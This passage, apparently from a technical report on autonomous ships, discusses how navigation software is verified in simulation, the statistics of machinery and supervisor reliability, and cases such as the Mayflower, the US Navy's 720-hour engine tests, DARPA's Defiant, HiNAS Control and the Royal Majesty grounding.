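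In a simulated test, the software being tested steers one ship. The other ships can follow the COLREGs, follow them partly or ignore them. A thorough test also simulates the sensors' output, including the effects of noise, gradual deterioration and complete failure. If the simulator instead supplies every ship's exact position, the test covers only the software's decisions. Oliver calls it dangerous to focus on the decision software in isolation, because the controlled inputs may not resemble what the sensors deliver at sea.

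Another program then scores each run, since there are too many for people to watch. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that DNV tried out with Norway's defence research establishment. Its score covers safety, compliance with the COLREGs and possibly efficiency. Without some measure of progress, software could earn a perfect safety score by steering away from every ship it met. Vasanthan and colleagues would still have human testers check individual runs, look into strange results and add cases from documented accidents.

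### Searching for failures

Nobody can simulate every possible encounter. Suppose the bearing, distance, course and speed of each other ship can each take ten values. Two other ships then give 100 million combinations, which would take about three years to run at one second per simulation. Three ships give a trillion combinations, which would take about 32,000 years, even without varying the weather or the sensors. Testers therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

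Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, developed one way to do this at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). They write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. For example, a ship might be required to stay more than 200 metres from every other ship. Each run then gets a robustness score rather than just a pass or fail. For this requirement, the score is the shortest distance during the run minus 200 metres, so a closest approach of 350 metres scores +150, while one of 120 metres scores −80 and violates the requirement.

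A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values between known points, then predicts the score for untested encounters, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The method picks an encounter where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high, simulates it, updates the model and repeats. It stops when it finds a violation, or when the model predicts with the chosen confidence that every encounter in the tested range meets the requirement.

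Torben and colleagues used the method to test whether the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel kept a safe distance, completed its mission and complied with the COLREGs. They verified some behaviour in a feasible time, and found violations that they thought would have been hard to detect by choosing cases manually or by brute force.

"Verified" here depends on the statistical model. A Gaussian process normally predicts similar scores for similar encounters, so it can miss a narrow range of encounters where the software suddenly behaves differently. Such ranges probably exist, given Pedersen and colleagues' warning about small changes. A 5° boundary where the software switches from one rule to another is an obvious place to look. The result also covers only the quantities that the testers varied.

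In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train the other ships to cause collisions. A learning program controls the routes of several ships and earns a reward for setting up an interception. It can observe only the inputs and outputs of the system under test, so it has to work from incomplete information and its memory of earlier moves. In their experiments, what the program had learned still worked in different traffic situations and after the researchers installed another version of the collision-avoidance system, which would make the program useful for retesting software after an update.

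Not every collision found this way is the software's fault, since no captain could always avoid several ships steering to hit his. Sitorus and colleagues therefore discourage abrupt turns by the attacking ships. They describe simulation as scalable but not exhaustive, because a search can find failures but cannot prove there are none. Yet one of their criteria for deeming a system safe is that a finite search found no failure. This criterion is too lenient unless the search was a good one, because a weak search would find no failure in almost any system.

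### The 55 benchmark encounters

A ship can meet another in five ways: head-on, crossing as the give-way ship, crossing as the stand-on ship, overtaking and being overtaken. That makes five situations with one other ship, 15 combinations with two and 35 with three. The total of 55 matches the size of DNV's set, so the set appears to cover every combination of duties towards up to three other ships, but each with only one arrangement of positions and speeds.

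It is also limited to power-driven ships in sight of one another, so it excludes fog, where different rules apply. Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, has proposed a set of 80 simulator scenarios that includes restricted visibility and coastal navigation.

DNV intended its 55 situations for rapid "pre-screening", to check that basic functions work. If the software fails any of them, the developer has to update it and start a new round.

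*Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (MarineLink, October 2026) reports that Robosys Automation tested its navigation software at the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) on DNV's 55 benchmark scenarios, presumably this set. The trial also included dense traffic based on AIS data, fishing vessels, navigation near the shore and randomly generated encounters. MARIN scored the software's performance, but the article does not give the scores, a pass mark or the number of encounters the software failed. It reads like the company's own account. Although the headline claims validation, the article describes the testbed as able to validate such systems only "once mature".

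MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (May 2026) makes similarly cautious claims. It describes an initial concept for assessing unmanned surface vehicles and presents the work as a step towards future certification. MARIN developed the concept over a year and a half for Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and COMMIT, the Dutch defence ministry's materiel and IT command. MARIN chose scenarios using the judgement of experienced seafarers and AIS data from two sea areas.

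The 55 encounters are not a random sample of real traffic, so even a perfect result on them would not put an upper limit on the failure rate there. If they were a random sample, zero failures would show only that the rate was below about 5% per encounter, with 95% confidence.

DNV also gives the set away, and its *maritime schema*, an open format for describing scenarios, makes the baseline cases easy to run. A developer can rerun the 55 encounters until the software passes, but the software may then handle those 55 better than slight variations on them. Testers can guard against this by altering the encounters at random or keeping some secret, so MARIN's randomly generated encounters may be more informative than the benchmark. A fixed public set is better suited to checking that an update has not broken something that used to work.

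### From the simulator to the sea

Suppose the software passes a large and varied simulated test. How often will it fail at sea? Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, study this problem for cars, and their reasoning applies equally to ships. If there are n types of encounter, the probability of failure in a random one is

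θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in an encounter of type i, and pᵢ is the share of real encounters that are of that type. Scenario tests can provide evidence about each θᵢ, but the shares have to come from real traffic.

Suppose the software fails in one of every 100,000 simple encounters and in one of every 100 that involve conflicting duties. If the second kind makes up 1% of the encounters on a route, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. If it makes up 10%, perhaps in a busy strait, the rate is about 1 in 1,000, about nine times as high, although the software and its test results are the same. Ships' AIS broadcasts can help to estimate how common each kind of encounter is, but traffic changes over time, and many small boats do not broadcast.

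For the same reason, a tester who has covered every type of encounter on a list still doesn't know the remaining risk. Zhao and colleagues also show that chosen scenarios do not always find more faults than random traffic does. Suppose testers divide 5,500 runs equally among 55 types of encounter, and the software's only fault causes a failure in 2% of encounters of one type. The 100 runs of that type have an 87% chance of finding the fault, however common the type is at sea.

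If only one real encounter in 10,000 is of that type, 5,500 random encounters have about a 1% chance of finding the fault, and the chosen scenarios are far more likely to find it. If one in five is of that type, the fault would cause a failure in one of every 250 encounters. Random encounters would then be almost certain to find it, but the chosen scenarios would still miss it 13% of the time.

All of this assumes that the software behaves in the simulator as it would at sea. To check this, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the simulator's failure rate with the rate in a sample of real tests. They illustrate the method with invented figures for a car that has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but with these figures the confidence is only 83%.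 Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. The simulator passes only after its developers have improved it and the simulated car has 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%).

The method works in this example because near misses are common. If ships collide in one of every 100,000 encounters, a sample of 500 real encounters will almost certainly contain no collisions, and a simulator that could never produce a collision would match it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a small sample is not enough when failures are rare. Testers also need evidence that the physical models are appropriate and that the developers built the simulator well.

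Oliver wants the Royal Navy to use simulation as evidence for approving autonomous vessels. His precedent is that IMO accepts computer models of fluid flow when manufacturers scale ballast-water treatment systems up or down, provided that experiments confirm the models' accuracy. Engineers can repeat such an experiment in a piping system fairly easily, but nobody is likely to repeat an encounter at sea with the same ships in the same positions and similar weather. Oliver also concedes that there is no trusted method for quantifying a simulation's uncertainty.

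Oliver proposes building confidence in stages. Engineers would measure how the real ship moves and compare this with the simulation model. They would then compare simulated encounters with real ones, starting with scale models if necessary, then moving to simple waters and finally to waters with other traffic. The navy could enter the estimated likelihood of a collision in the kind of risk matrix it already uses. Because the software will keep changing, he suggests retesting it every three months at first.

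His example uses a collision likelihood of one in a million. A fast simulator could run the three million collision-free encounters that the zero-failure bound requires for that figure, but Littlewood and Strigini's doubt about whether the simulator is correct would remain. Engineers can thoroughly check the movements of the simulated hull, but they have no comparable way to check the simulated reaction of a tired fishing skipper to a ship with no one on the bridge.

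Simulation is easier to justify for finding faults than for measuring a failure rate. Pedersen and colleagues point out in their paper on the 55 encounters that common situations will mostly arise in the first months or years of operation, while others may take 10, 100 or even 1,000 years to occur. Sea trials and a closely supervised pilot period can expose failures in the common situations. Simulation can test the rare ones without waiting for them to occur or staging dangerous encounters between real ships.

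A simulated collision is useful even when nobody knows how often such an encounter occurs. Engineers can replay it, work out what went wrong and correct the software. If the collision resulted from an error in the simulator, they have lost some time. Zhao and colleagues consider it far more serious when the simulator misses a hazard.

Testers can check some of these findings on the water. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, by Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel, describes tests at the German Aerospace Center in which a real vessel responds to simulated ships, so testers can stage a near-collision without endangering the crew.

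*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) shows how simulation results can fit into a larger safety case. In contract-based design, each component guarantees something if certain assumptions hold. A ferry's collision-avoidance software might guarantee a minimum distance from other boats if the sensors detect every boat within a given range. Simulated runs can support that guarantee, but the developer needs separate evidence that the sensors meet the assumption.

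Oliver's proposal covers only navigation. He sees a significant gap in the assurance of the rest of the vessel, including engine-room watchkeeping, machinery reliability and fuel management.

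## Engines without engineers: the Mayflower and the US Navy's uncrewed vessels

A ship can avoid every collision and still drift onto rocks because a fuel pump has stopped. On a conventional ship, engineers prevent many such breakdowns and repair others at sea. An owner who wants to sail without engineers has to find a substitute for each of their tasks:

| What engineers do at sea | What can replace them | What is still missing |
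|---|---|---|
| Watch temperatures, pressures and tank levels | Sensors and alarms | Noises, smells and small leaks that no sensor covers |
| Clean filters, top up oil, change worn parts | Duplicate filters, larger tanks, more work in port | A remedy for parts that wear out before the next port |
| Restart machinery after a shutdown | Automatic or remote restart | A way to remove whatever caused the shutdown |
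| Repair a broken part | A second machine that takes over | A repair to the first machine |
| Fight fires and flooding | Fixed extinguishers, pumps, sealed compartments | Someone to deal with whatever these do not stop |

Monitoring is the easiest task to replace. Many merchant ships already leave the engine room unattended at night, with alarms that wake the duty engineer. An operator can also move the chief engineer ashore, where the engineer can still detect a leaking pipe but cannot tighten the joint.

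Manual work is harder to replace. In *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, Eriksen (2021) analysed maintenance plans and working hours from conventional ships and judged maintenance poorly suited to automation. Large ships need a lot of maintenance, and removing the crew hardly reduces it, so people have to do it in port instead. Eriksen found maintenance less of an obstacle on small ships.

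*Reliability Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Islam, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review that is not peer reviewed, reports that most studies of these ships concern navigation, control or regulation, with little on propulsion and machinery. Its count of publications ends in 2021, so the balance may have shifted since.

### The Mayflower's broken coupling

ProMare, a non-profit marine research group, and IBM built the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an uncrewed trimaran, to cross the Atlantic from Plymouth, England. It ran on solar power, and a generator started automatically when the batteries needed charging.

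According to IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021), the ship left on 15 June 2021 and covered 450 nautical miles in three days, at an average of 7 knots. On the evening of 17 June it lost full power. ProMare's team examined the problem remotely, concluded that the generator probably had a mechanical fault that only a person on the spot could repair, and ordered the ship home. It kept going for 30 hours before its speed dropped to about 3 knots. It then loitered to save power for its communications and cameras until a support boat reached it and the team attached a line.

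Back at base, ProMare found a fracture in the flexible metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust. ProMare's president told Professional Mariner that the coupling was a small, commercially available part and that nobody had foreseen its failure. The ship also had solar panels, but in bad weather they could not supply enough electricity to continue the voyage, so the generator had no real backup in those conditions.

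The navigation software, called the AI Captain, apparently kept working throughout. IBM says it correctly assessed its surroundings and avoided hazards, and the team could update the control software during the recovery. While the ship waited for a tow, the project posted that its computer systems were working fine (The Maritime Executive, *Mechanical Problem Stops Mayflower Autonomous Research Vessel*, 2021). The project's director, Brett Phaneuf, told Fortune (2021) that "boats always break" but that the AI part had not.

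The evidence for the mechanical fault is much better than the evidence for the software. ProMare had the broken coupling itself, whereas the praise for the AI Captain comes from the people who built it, and IBM's account doesn't include how many hazards the software met. Even if the software made no mistakes during the three-day run, the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above about one a day.

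The coupling also shows why machinery is less reliable than its parts. If a ship has 1,000 parts that can each stop it, and each fails on average once in 1,000 years, the ship will stop about once a year. An engineer on board can repair whichever part fails, but the designer of an uncrewed ship has to decide in advance which parts to strengthen or duplicate, and nobody at ProMare had thought of the coupling.

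ProMare ordered a new generator and redesigned the coupling. *AI AI, Captain! Mayflower AI Ship Crosses the Atlantic Ocean* reported that the ship crossed from Plymouth, England, to Plymouth, Massachusetts, in 2022, with a few stops to deal with problems. The voyage showed that the ship could cross an ocean, but not that it could do so without visits from people.

### One failure in 1.2 years

One ship's breakdowns are weak evidence of how often ships in general break down. *Assessment of the Technological Maturity of Marine Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) estimates the mean time to failure of the combined systems that guide, navigate, control, power and propel a typical vessel. Simulations based on failures in the field gave a figure of 1.2 years, or 438 days.

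If the failure rate is constant, the probability of completing a passage of t days without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−t/438)

The chance of completing a 30-day passage without a failure is 93.4%, so about one passage in fifteen includes a failure. A ship at sea all year would have a 43% chance of avoiding failure, and ten such ships would have about eight failures a year on average. To complete 99% of 30-day passages without a failure, a ship would need a mean time to failure of about eight years. To complete 99.9%, it would need 82 years.

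Whether 93.4% is good enough depends on whether anyone aboard can make repairs. A mean time to failure that is tolerable on a crewed ship can be unacceptable on an uncrewed one that has to wait in mid-ocean for a tug.

The estimate may make uncrewed ships look more reliable than they are. The field data presumably come mostly from vessels whose crews maintained the equipment, and the same equipment would probably fail sooner if left unattended for a month. The constant failure rate is also a simplification, because some faults appear soon after installation and others only with wear.

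### Spare systems and shared causes

The obvious remedy is redundant machinery. Suppose a ship has two complete systems like the one in the 2022 study, and either can complete a passage on its own. Each has a 6.6% chance of failing during a 30-day passage. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.066 × 0.066, or about 0.44%, so the ship completes about 99.6% of its passages.

But some failures affect both systems at once. Contaminated fuel can stop two engines that draw from the same tank. Flooding can put everything in one compartment out of action, and a software error can shut down every generator that runs the same program. Engineers call these common-cause failures. A simple model assigns a fraction β of each system's failures to shared causes and treats the rest as independent. For two systems with a mean time to failure T, the probability of success is then

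R(t) = e^(−βt/T) × [1 − (1 − e^(−(1−β)t/T))²]

The first factor is the probability that no shared cause of failure occurs, and the second is the probability that at least one system does not fail from its own separate faults. The table uses 10% for β only as an illustration.

| Time at sea | One system | Two, fully independent | Two, with 10% shared causes | Three, with 10% shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
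| 30 days | 93.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 90 days | 81.4% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| 1 year | 43.5% | 68.0% | 66.4% | 78.5% |

On the 30-day passage, shared causes more than double the chance of losing both systems, from 0.44% to 1.04%. A third system then helps only a little, and no number of further systems would raise the chance of keeping at least one working above 99.3%, because a shared cause stops them all. Money is then better spent on separate fuel tanks, separate compartments and equipment from different suppliers. Over a year, the main problem is instead that each system is more likely than not to fail from its own faults, and nobody is there to repair the first before the second fails.

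Redundancy therefore helps much more with a crew aboard. If two systems fail independently and an engineer can repair either one within a day while the other keeps the ship moving, both will be out of action together on only about 0.03% of 30-day passages. Without repairs the figure is 0.44%, about fourteen times as high. An engineer can also fix some problems that affect both systems, for example by changing clogged filters on both engines.

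Eriksen reached a similar view from his case studies. He found that more redundancy in the machinery can make failure on an unmanned ship significantly less likely. But he still considered reliability "a very serious obstacle" because of dependent failures, the uncertain nature of breakdowns and the lack of repair at sea.

A spare can also break while it is idle, without anyone noticing until the ship needs it. The usual precaution is a proof test, in which someone runs the equipment to check that it works. In an example from the 2022 study, emergency support systems ashore would need a proof test every 22 days to reach safety integrity level 3, which for equipment used on demand means failing at most once in 1,000 demands. A ship that stays out for 90 days would need to test its spare machinery automatically or by remote control.

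### The 720-hour test

The US Navy began planning large uncrewed vessels before anyone had shown that their engines could run for weeks without attention. The largest type, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, was to be 200 to 300 feet long and carry missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) explains that the defence committees in Congress doubted that the Navy had allowed enough time to develop key technologies and work out how to use the vessels. The Navy revised its plans to make land-based tests of propulsion equipment a central part of them.

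Congress wrote the demand for evidence into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, the annual defence law. According to the U.S. Navy (2024), the Act required the Navy to complete a 720-hour engine test before it began developing large uncrewed vessels. A separate provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), covered vessels bought with research money. Before awarding a contract, the Navy had to certify that critical equipment, including engines, generators and the navigation system, had worked in a form representative of the vessel. Section 227 set no minimum running time.

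In June 2021 the Navy asked engine makers whether they could run the tests at their own sites, possibly with engineers from ABS as witnesses, according to a notice in SAM Daily (2021). The tests allowed no intervention, repairs or preventive maintenance for 720 continuous hours (30 days).

Six teams passed between December 2023 and September 2024, with engines from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU. The Navy concluded that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an unmanned ship for 30 days without maintenance.

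That conclusion is only partly justified. Many of engineers' monthly jobs deal with gradual wear, such as degrading oil and clogging filters. A single 30-day run is good evidence that the oil and filters in that model of engine will last 30 days under a similar load, because engines of the same model should wear in much the same way.

One 720-hour run without a failure is only weak evidence about random failures. By the zero-failure bound, it shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time to failure is above 240 hours, or ten days. Pooling all six runs would raise this bound to 60 days, but the teams tested different engines. Even an engine with a mean time to failure of 60 days would fail on about 39% of 30-day voyages.

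Passing the test also means less if a team may start again after a failure. An engine with a mean time to failure of just 30 days has a 37% chance of passing on any one attempt and a 75% chance of passing at least once in three. The last team ran its tests in Utah from 19 June to 5 September 2024. That is 78 days, 48 more than the test itself takes, and the Navy didn't explain the difference in its announcement. Setting up the equipment or earlier failed attempts could account for it.

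A test stand in Utah also doesn't expose an engine to a ship's rolling, salt air or faults in the other equipment on board. The Mayflower's engine trouble began in a coupling, and a test of the generator alone could easily have missed it.

Congress changed the rule in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reproduces the new law, which repeals the section of the 2021 Act that had limited these programmes and sets a new 720-hour requirement:

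- Any contract for the detailed design or construction of a medium or large uncrewed vessel must include a demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours without maintenance or repair.
- The demonstration can take place on land or at sea, with equipment representative of the vessel.
- The Navy cannot accept delivery until it has certified to Congress that the demonstration succeeded.
- Until then, it can make financing payments of no more than 80% under the contract, or 90% if the contractor is a small business.

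The Navy can now sign a contract before it has the evidence, but it cannot accept the vessel until it has that evidence. Seapower, the magazine of the Navy League, described the change as a way to let more of the industry take part. The evidence should also be more relevant, because it will concern a particular vessel's equipment rather than an engine the Navy might use one day. However, the law requires a demonstration on "any of the following" and then lists the propulsion system and the electrical system, so a contractor could argue that testing one of them is enough.

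Warships are exempt from most of the international safety rules for merchant ships, so the lack of a settled procedure for certifying autonomous merchant ships cannot have held the Navy back. Congress imposed this requirement partly because it doubted that the machinery could survive an ocean crossing, so in this case the legal barrier to removing crews resulted from missing evidence. The Navy also postponed its first purchase of a large vessel by two years, from 2025 to 2027, partly to allow for machinery reliability tests.

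Passing the tests did not lead directly to an order, though. In 2025 the Navy merged its medium and large programmes into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in April that the Navy had cancelled the competition for it. Companies that complete a demonstration at sea can now receive production or service contracts without further competition, and the Navy wants the first vessels in the 2027 fiscal year. Gassler and Trinque add that the Navy can expose these vessels to more risk than crewed ships. This lowers the reliability it needs, because a breakdown that would endanger a crew may only mean losing a fairly cheap vessel.

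### Defiant, a ship with no room for a crew

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has gone further with its No Manning Required Ship programme, or NOMARS. Its demonstration vessel, the USX-1 Defiant, is 180 feet long and weighs 240 tonnes unloaded. Diamond (2025) reported from the christening, in *No crew required*, that the ship has no bridge, galley or berths. It uses commercial components, and its hull is simple enough for yards that normally build tugs and yachts. Because it has no passageways for people, the ship is only as wide as its largest piece of equipment.

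Besides space for quarters, a ship that can carry people needs ventilation, safety equipment and a layout that suits them. Captain Matt Lewis, who manages the Navy's unmanned vessel programmes, said that this adds "a lot of other requirements and cost and complications", as Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025) reported. The 2025 law barred the Navy from ordering the first batch of its Modular Attack Surface Craft unless the vessels had no support systems for people.

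But this choice also removes the usual way to gather evidence safely, which is to sail with engineers aboard until they have little left to do. The Navy had already done some of this with optionally crewed prototypes such as Ranger and Mariner, which helped it learn which problems appear first when nobody is aboard, including fouled sensors and faulty fuel systems. Some of those lessons should carry over to Defiant, but the evidence for its reliability still has to come from its own trials. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the project, calls reliability without people aboard "the new hardest problem".

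DARPA designed Defiant to operate for up to a year without human intervention. The log records what it has done so far:

- In September 2025 it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to Port Hueneme in California in five days.
- At Port Hueneme it reached nearly 20 knots, docked and undocked under its own control, and took on water through a refuelling probe with nobody aboard. The supplying vessel still had a crew.
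- It sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of September.
- It stayed there over the winter for engineering changes to improve its reliability, and returned to the water in February 2026.
- By late March it was in final acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery-control software.

The refuelling test shows how design can replace work normally done by crew on deck. The two ocean passages show that Defiant can travel long distances without a crew, but neither lasted more than about two weeks. The winter's work suggests that DARPA found weaknesses in the ship, which is the purpose of such a trial, but it also means that the September miles were partly a test of an earlier version.

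DARPA has since gone back to the electrical system. In November 2026 the boat builder Arc announced that it would supply Defiant's power management and electrical systems (*ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM*, press release in Seapower, 2026). Arc says the system will tolerate faults, monitor itself and recover from failures without help. People will also be able to start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to require a technician. These are a supplier's claims about equipment it is still developing. Arc also gives Defiant's endurance as up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's figure.

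To show with 95% confidence that Defiant has a 90% chance of completing a 90-day mission, DARPA would need about seven ship-years of operation without a failure. For a one-year mission, it would need about 28. A 90% chance of completing the one-year mission would also require a mean time to failure of about nine and a half years, compared with 1.2 years for the typical vessel in the 2022 study.

Defiant alone would take too long to build up that record. Thirty identical vessels could do it in about a year if none failed, but the Navy would have to buy them before it had the record.

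## Supervised navigation: what a human fallback adds

Most merchant shipowners are not ready to build a vessel like Defiant, but they can let software steer and keep an officer on the bridge to take over when it goes wrong. The main argument for starting this way is that the software does not have to be shown to be as reliable if an officer can step in.

Suppose the software has λ dangerous failures per ship-year, meaning failures that would end in a serious accident if nobody stepped in, and the officer misses a fraction m of them. The rate of serious accidents caused by the software is then

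a = λ × m

The illustrative target is again one serious accident per 1,000 ship-years. If the officer catches 99% of dangerous failures, the software can have one such failure every 10 ship-years and still meet the target. Under the zero-failure bound, its developer needs 30 ship-years without a dangerous failure to show this, rather than the 3,000 needed without an officer.

| Failures the officer catches | Failure rate the software may have | Failure-free ship-years needed (95% confidence) |
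|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 ship-years | 3,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 1 a year | 3 |

Four ships would need 750 years to complete the test without a supervisor, but only 7.5 years with one who catches 99% of failures. The supervisor also makes the test safer by catching most failures before they do harm.

### Measuring the catch rate

The 99% is also a claim about reliability that someone has to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that officers miss no more than 1% of dangerous failures, a researcher has to watch them deal with about 300 and miss none. Software that fails once in 10 ship-years takes about 3,000 ship-years to produce 300 failures, and supervision was meant to make such a long test unnecessary.

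The same is true of any catch rate. The researcher needs about 3/m failures, and one occurs every 1/λ ship-years on average, so the total is 3/(λm), or 3/a, ship-years. Supervision therefore doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed if all of it has to come from ordinary service. And if the software completes its 30 ship-years without a failure, the test will provide no evidence about how well the officers catch failures, because they will have had none to catch.

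Supervision therefore saves time only if researchers can measure the catch rate somewhere else, most obviously in a bridge simulator, where they can stage 300 failures in a few months. (To be 95% confident of both figures at once, they would need about 370 staged failures and 37 ship-years.) But a volunteer in a simulator probably expects something to go wrong within the hour, unlike an officer on the fortieth quiet night of a voyage.

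The measured catch rate also depends on which failures a study stages. Suppose 90% of dangerous failures happen in open water, where officers miss one in 1,000, and 10% happen in crowded straits, where they miss one in five. Overall they miss about 2%, so the accident rate is twice the target, and nearly all the accidents happen in the straits. A study that staged failures only in open water would report a catch rate of 99.9%.

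Supervised trials at sea produce many records of officers taking over from the software, but these records are hard to interpret. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a standard way to classify a supervisor's responses as hits, misses, false alarms or correct rejections. At sea, nobody can make these classifications with confidence. If the officer takes over and the ship passes clear, the software might have turned a minute later anyway. If the officer does nothing and no accident follows, the software may have been right, or the safe outcome may have been luck.

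Suppose officers take over 40 times per ship-year. If one takeover in 400 prevented an accident, the software has one dangerous failure every 10 ship-years, which meets the requirement that applies if officers catch 99% of such failures. If one takeover in ten prevented an accident, the software has four dangerous failures per ship-year and misses that requirement by a factor of 40. The log of takeovers would look the same in both cases. Developers can replay each takeover in a simulator without the officer's intervention, but the result depends on their assumptions about how other ships would have reacted.

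### HiNAS Control and its type approval

HiNAS Control, made by HD Hyundai's subsidiary Avikus, is a commercial product that uses this division of labour. It detects other vessels with infrared cameras, radar and AIS, and controls the ship's heading and engine speed to follow a route and avoid collisions. Avikus' *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance* describes the product as a "Level 2" assistive system, which is different from IMO's second degree of autonomy, where the ship is controlled from another location. A certified officer must always be on the bridge, can override the system at any time and remains responsible for the ship. Since 2023, HD Hyundai has fitted it as standard on the ships it builds, and Avikus reports more than 500 orders.

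Avikus and the classification society DNV spent over three years working out what such a system should have to do and how to check it. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, most of them at DNV, explain that this was necessary because early projects had to qualify their technology case by case, which led to inconsistent views of what safety required and much extra engineering. DNV issued a design verification report in 2023 and a design certificate in June 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reported in April that HiNAS Control had received full type approval. According to Avikus, it is the first mass-produced system of its kind, designed for many types of vessel, to receive this approval.

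A type approval certifies a product's design, so a classification society does not have to reassess it for every ship. Avikus says DNV examined HiNAS Control's collision avoidance under the COLREGs, its alarms, its display of navigational information and its control of the ship. The company also says owners can now install the system without additional verification.

If HiNAS Control's approval works like DNV's approvals of two systems from another manufacturer, Kongsberg Maritime, owners avoid repeating the tests, but some checks remain. DNV's *Type Approval Certificate* for a Kongsberg thruster control system accepts the product on all ships that DNV classes, but applies only to its design principle and programmed functions. For the other Kongsberg system, DNV requires the supplier to submit any differences from the approved version, and issues a separate certificate for each delivery.

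The approval doesn't allow the officer to leave the bridge. When DNV issued the design certificate, its regional manager called it a step towards a ship notation with "decision support as mode of operation" (Avikus, 2025).

DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* compares decision support to a co-pilot whose advice the operator can follow or ignore. In DNV's next category, supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for agreement, but a person can stop it. A system that steers around other ships by itself seems closer to supervised autonomy. If the 2026 approval is on the same basis as the 2025 certificate, DNV has approved the product for a more limited role than it can physically perform.

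The approval does not replace the consent of flag and coastal states either. Avikus' chief executive says it shows that the technology meets global standards of safety and reliability. But the company's announcement does not mention a failure rate, the number of test encounters, or any test of how often officers respond to the alarms in time.

The Avikus brochure *Hyundai Intelligent Navigation Assistant System* advertises 30 days of autonomous navigation with one button click per day. A single run of that length, like the US Navy's 720-hour engine tests, is weak evidence about random failures, but it suggests that the officer may have very little to do.

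The growing fleet could provide much better evidence. If 500 ships each used the system for a year without a serious accident, we could be 95% confident that software and officer together have fewer than one serious accident per 167 ship-years. That record would not show how safe the software is without the officer. In the meantime, owners still pay their officers, so the product has to justify its price through other benefits, such as lower fuel use and a lighter workload.

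### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. The next night the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

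The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the navigation system failed without alerting anyone:

1. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. These estimates did not allow for wind or current.
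2. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters. But it was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm.
3. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check that mark, because they expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellites to send blank data or none.
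4. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead reckoning. Both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed.

For about 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship west of its track while the display showed it on course. The officers plotted its position on a chart every hour, but they took each position from the GPS receiver, so none of the roughly thirty plots was an independent check. A second receiver, which used radio stations ashore, showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had been faulty earlier.

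On the last evening the crew missed several more chances. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and did not confirm it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported red lights high above the water, where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

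These officers had often dealt with poor GPS signals. The map on the radar would jump about, the autopilot's alarm would usually sound, and they had learned to switch modes until the signal recovered. The NTSB suggests that this taught them to rely on the alarm, which was supposed to be a backup, instead of reading the receiver's own display. They were good at catching failures with obvious signs, which this one lacked. A single catch rate for the crew would hide the difference between obvious failures and ones like this.

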